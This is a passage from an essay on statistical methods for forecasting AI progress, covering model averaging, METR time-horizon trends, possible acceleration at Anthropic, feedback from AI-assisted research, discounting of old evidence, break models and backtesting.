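| Population | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Share of people with completed higher education | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Investment as a share of output | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Landlocked country | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Number of variables above their prior | 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

An economist who used only the first period would have learned almost nothing about which variables matter. Inclusion probabilities are even less stable across the 20-year periods. The fertility rate's is 0.13 for 1970–1990, 0.98 for 1980–2000 and 0.46 for 1990–2010.

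Bruns and Ioannidis think these changes partly reflect real changes in what explains growth. The variables' rankings are more similar for periods that overlap more, and Bruns and Ioannidis would expect pure noise to shift them more erratically. Better measurement can't explain every change, because the inclusion probability of a country's land area rose from 0.04 to 0.29 even though errors in measuring land area were never large. But the similarity between overlapping periods is only suggestive evidence, because a one-off shock to a few countries would also affect every period that contains it.

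Periods that don't overlap avoid that problem. The correlation between rankings is only 0.16 for 1960–1980 and 1980–2000, 0.06 for 1965–1985 and 1985–2005, and 0.24 for 1970–1990 and 1990–2010. All three confidence intervals include zero, so the ranking from one 20-year period was a poor guide to the next. Bruns and Ioannidis can't tell whether the growth process itself changed or whether their linear models left out something, such as effects that depend on how rich a country already is.

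Someone forecasting AI progress can't easily copy this design. The economists had 63 countries in every period, but splitting 40 AI systems into four periods leaves only ten in each.

### A bend in the time-horizon trend

The time-horizon trend has become steeper. The doubling time fell from about 210 days in METR's original estimate to roughly 110 days in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Between those estimates, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August.

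These figures don't show whether the trend bent once or has steepened gradually. The reanalysis that compared four growth curves included none with a sharp break. A later refit of METR's data added one and placed the break in early 2024, with a slope of 0.41 before it and 3.14 after. When the refit used stacking to combine this broken line with a straight line, the broken line received 64% of the weight. Its author called this only a lean toward the broken line, since both lines fit almost equally well. A stacking weight also isn't the probability that a model is correct.

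Part of the bend may come from the way METR measures difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI systems. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

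METR's revised time horizon estimates are about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and two hours for o3 in 2025, so the leading systems crossed this easy stretch around the time of the apparent bend. Steady improvement in ability would have looked like an acceleration during the crossing, but it should have looked like a slowdown once the leading systems passed 30 minutes. The doubling time has kept falling, so Fithian's result probably explains only part of the bend.

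Errors in the human completion times seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less robust, and counting failed human attempts, for example, raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

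The November estimate is also hard to compare with earlier ones because METR changed the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the previous set, so METR had to add longer tasks to keep measuring progress. But METR (2026) had already found that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. Some of the difference between 131 days in January and 110 days in November may come from the new mix.

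The time horizon may also be becoming a worse guide to ordinary work. METR's update included tasks that need judgement, such as designing new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that projections of METR's horizons at 80% reliability are 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI published on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's equivalent.

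A large gap is unsurprising, since METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas real work is messier and requires more context. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October, which matters more for forecasting than the size of the gap. If that continues, a model that predicts METR's time horizons well will increasingly overestimate how much real work AI systems can do.

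### A jump or a faster slope at Anthropic

The public version of METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed relies mostly on Anthropic's variant of a capability index from Epoch AI. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's systems gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its systems are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

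A faster year can mean a one-off jump, a lasting change in slope, or both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that Anthropic's public systems alone could fit a single jump when the company introduced its larger Claude Mythos systems, and no other change in pace. The unreleased systems in METR's data don't fit that explanation. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well.

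The distinction affects next year's forecast. METR's trend for the past year is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

| Interpretation of the past year | Expected gain next year, in points |
|---|---|
| A jump only | 15 |
| A jump and a slope 1.63 times as steep | 25 |
| A slope 1.9 times as steep | 29 |

The causes also seem to have changed within the year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. A regression that included AI use in research and covered the whole year would mix the two periods. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the 80% is a judgement,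 not a regression result.

Such a change can also go unrecognised for a while. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the systems Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### When capability affects its own drivers

If AI systems do part of the research, capability becomes a cause of the algorithmic progress that raises capability. Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to see how large this effect would have to be. Let $s$ be the share of past progress that came from better software, with compute supplying the rest. If total progress doubles and the contribution of compute stays the same, software progress must speed up by a factor of

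$$\frac{2-(1-s)}{s}=\frac{1+s}{s}$$

This is 3 if $s$ is one half and 2.5 if $s$ is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, but stresses that it is very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure of about 12, which is encouraging, but people are not very good at judging how much AI speeds up their own work.

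Because of this feedback, a forecaster has to simulate AI research labour and capability together. In the earlier examples, the forecaster chose a future path for compute and read off the capability that each model predicted. The forecaster cannot choose a path for AI research labour in the same way, because that labour depends on the capability being forecast.

A simple version shows the effect. Let $C$ be capability, $C_0$ its current level, $r$ the current pace and $\phi$ the amount by which each extra point of capability raises the pace:

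$$\frac{dC}{dt}=r+\phi\,(C-C_0),\qquad C-C_0=\frac{r}{\phi}\left(e^{\phi t}-1\right)$$

With $r=2$ points a year and $\phi=0.25$, capability rises by 8.9 points in three years, compared with 6 points without feedback. If a compute slowdown cuts the initial pace to 1.5 points a year, the loss over three years is 1.5 points without feedback but 2.2 points with it, because less capable systems also do less research. A model that treats AI research labour as fixed would leave out the extra loss. $\phi$ is hard to estimate because the period of clear AI acceleration is only about a year long, and $\phi$ could fall as good ideas become scarcer.

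### Letting old evidence fade

Ordinary BMA gives the oldest observation as much influence on the weights as the newest. Adrian Raftery, Miroslav Kárný and Pavel Ettler introduced dynamic model averaging in 2010 to relax this. They were predicting the thickness of metal strip from a rolling mill, where the best model could change during production. Before each update, their method raises every model's weight to a power $\alpha$ slightly below one:

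$$w_{j,t}\;\propto\;w_{j,t-1}^{\,\alpha}\;\,p(y_t\mid D_{t-1},M_j)$$

Here $w_{j,t}$ is the weight of model $j$ after observation $t$, and $D_{t-1}$ is the earlier data. Raising the weights to the power $\alpha$ moves them closer together before the new observation arrives. For two models, the method multiplies the log odds by $\alpha$ and then adds the log of the new Bayes factor. Evidence from 10 observations ago therefore counts $\alpha^{10}$ times as much as evidence from the latest one.

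Suppose an old model leads a new one by a billion to one. Conditions then change, and every observation favours the new model by 3 to 1. Ordinary updating needs 19 observations to reverse the lead, since $3^{18}$ is less than a billion and $3^{19}$ is more. With $\alpha=0.8$, it takes only eight. This setting also limits how sure the forecaster can become. If the 3-to-1 evidence continues forever, the log odds for the new model approach $\ln 3/(1-0.8)$, so the odds never exceed $3^5$, or 243 to 1.

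| $\alpha$ | Observations needed to reverse the lead | Highest odds that steady 3-to-1 evidence can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary BMA) | 19 | No limit |
| 0.99 | 18 | About $5\times10^{47}$ to 1 |
| 0.95 | 13 | About 3.5 billion to 1 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 59,049 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 243 to 1 |

The limit is also useful because it stops an old model from building up an overwhelming lead. If the forecaster had used $\alpha=0.8$ from the beginning and the old model had received steady 3-to-1 support, its lead would be at most 243 to 1, and four observations would reverse it. With ordinary updating, the new model would need about as many observations to catch up as the old one had accumulated.

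A small $\alpha$ does harm when nothing has changed. Suppose 60% of observations favour model A by 4 to 1 and the other 40% favour model B by 4 to 1, permanently. Ordinary BMA eventually gives nearly all the weight to A, the better model. With $\alpha=0.8$, the method effectively relies on the last five or so observations. That is very few if they are noisy, so the weights keep shifting by chance, and B has the higher weight about a quarter of the time.

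AI data also arrive irregularly, so it makes more sense to discount by calendar time than by observation. If developers release ten AI systems in one month, applying $\alpha=0.8$ per observation reduces the influence of evidence from before that month to 11% of what it was. To halve the influence of old evidence every year, the forecaster would instead use $\alpha=0.5^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the number of years since the previous release. A second system released on the same day then causes no extra discounting.

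The coefficients inside each model can also become outdated. If the compute model estimates one fixed coefficient from ten years of data, changing the model's weight doesn't update that coefficient. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler therefore used a second discount, which makes each model's coefficients depend more on recent observations.

### Changing coefficients, breaks and dynamic stacking

A model with time-varying coefficients represents gradual change directly. In the simplest version, the coefficient drifts at random:

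$$y_t=\beta_t x_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \beta_t=\beta_{t-1}+\eta_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is the random change since the previous period. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* builds on models of this kind, and notes that their uncertainty accumulates over time. If the coefficient has a standard error of 0.1 today and drifts with a standard deviation of 0.2 a year, its standard deviation four years from now is 0.41. This is an honest consequence of not knowing how the effect will change. The central forecast still assumes that today's effect continues, however, so the model adapts to change without anticipating any.

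Letting both coefficients drift also makes it harder to separate the effect of compute from that of release date. The two predictors are correlated, and the model must re-estimate their effects in every period, possibly from only a few new systems.

An explicit break model suits a sudden change better. It has one slope before the break, another after it, and an unknown break date. The forecaster should spread the prior over all plausible dates. If the break could fall in any of 20 quarters, each quarter gets a twentieth of the break model's prior, which makes it harder to mistake random variation for a break. The new slope depends mostly on the data after the break. If those data cover half the original period and half the systems, the slope's standard error is about 2.8 times as large as with the full data.

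In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used breaks to forecast scaling curves, which relate an AI system's performance to quantities such as its size or training data. They generated artificial curves with up to three breaks and trained a network to predict the rest of a curve from its beginning. The network can infer how many breaks have already happened. But for curves whose error is still falling, they chose not to train it on unexpected future breaks. They considered these "inherently too difficult to predict", and including them would have made the forecasts very wide and inaccurate.

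Assuming no more breaks is sensible for a scaling curve, but probably not for a forecast of AI progress several years ahead. A forecaster can add a prior for future breaks. If breaks arrive at random about once every four years, the chance of at least one in the next three years is 53%. When the data contain only one or two breaks, the rate is mostly guesswork, and so are the size and direction of the next break.

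Dynamic stacking changes the weights without needing a theory of how conditions change. At each date, it chooses the weights for which the combined forecast would have best predicted past observations, each from the data before it. In *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking*, every past forecast counts equally, so the weights can still adjust slowly after a break.

The difference is large in a simple case. Model A gives a probability of 0.8 to each of the first 30 outcomes and 0.2 to each of the next ten, while model B does the reverse. Both start with equal weights:

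| Method | Weight on model B after all 40 outcomes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BMA | About one in a trillion |
| Stacking on all 40 forecasts | 8% |
| Dynamic model averaging, $\alpha=0.8$ | 99.6% |
| Stacking on the last ten forecasts | 100% |

The last two methods do best here only because the change is real and lasting. If the next ten outcomes favoured A again, both methods would at first be almost entirely wrong.

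None of these methods can give weight to a driver that is missing from the candidate set. They may attribute its effects to a predictor that is in the set, so the forecast can look good even though the explanation is wrong. Suppose reinforcement learning raises progress from 1.0 to 1.5 points a year while compute growth stays the same, and the only model predicts progress from compute growth, with a coefficient that can change over time. The coefficient rises by half, and the model fits recent data well. If compute growth then halves, the model predicts 0.75 points a year. But if the extra 0.5 doesn't depend on compute, the right answer is 1.0. The forecaster has to notice the new driver, find a way to measure it and add it to the set.

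### Testing on later releases

A forecaster can compare these methods by pretending to stand at each past date. For each one, the forecaster fits every model to the data available then, calculates the weights, and forecasts the next releases. The score for a method is the sum of the log probabilities it gave to what happened:

$$S=\sum_t \ln p(y_{t+1}\mid D_t)$$

Plotting each method's running score shows when one began to fall behind. The total score alone can hide this, because many stable months can outweigh a bad failure when the drivers of progress change.

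The test should use the figures that were available at the time. METR later more than halved its estimate for one GPT-4 system, so a test with today's figures would give the 2023 forecaster a correction that nobody had made yet. The forecaster should also choose $\alpha$ from earlier data only, because a value chosen to fit the 2024 bend can't show how well the method would have handled that bend in advance.

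*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast from January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 led with a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra predicted a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative.

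This single release is weaker evidence about the trend than it seems. Starting from METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, a seven-month doubling time predicts 6.8 hours for Opus 4.6, and a doubling time of 131 days predicts 8.0 hours. The measurement's 95% interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, contains both predictions. If that interval reflects the measurement error on a logarithmic scale, the result favours the faster trend by only about 1.2 to 1.

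The November results fit the January forecast better. The highest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report is 27 hours, close to Cotra's median of 24. The comparison is loose because METR measured that horizon on harder tasks, and the old tasks might have given a higher figure. For a clean test, forecasters would need to agree in advance on a fixed set of tasks, or on how to convert results between sets.

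Even a clean record provides little evidence about a break that hasn't happened yet. Suppose one model includes feedback from AI research and another doesn't. Before the feedback becomes strong, their forecasts for the next release differ by 0.05 points, while individual systems vary around either forecast with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the feedback model is right, data from ten releases typically multiplies the odds in its favour by only about 1.15. Once the feedback makes the forecasts differ by a full point, data from one release typically multiplies those odds by about 260.
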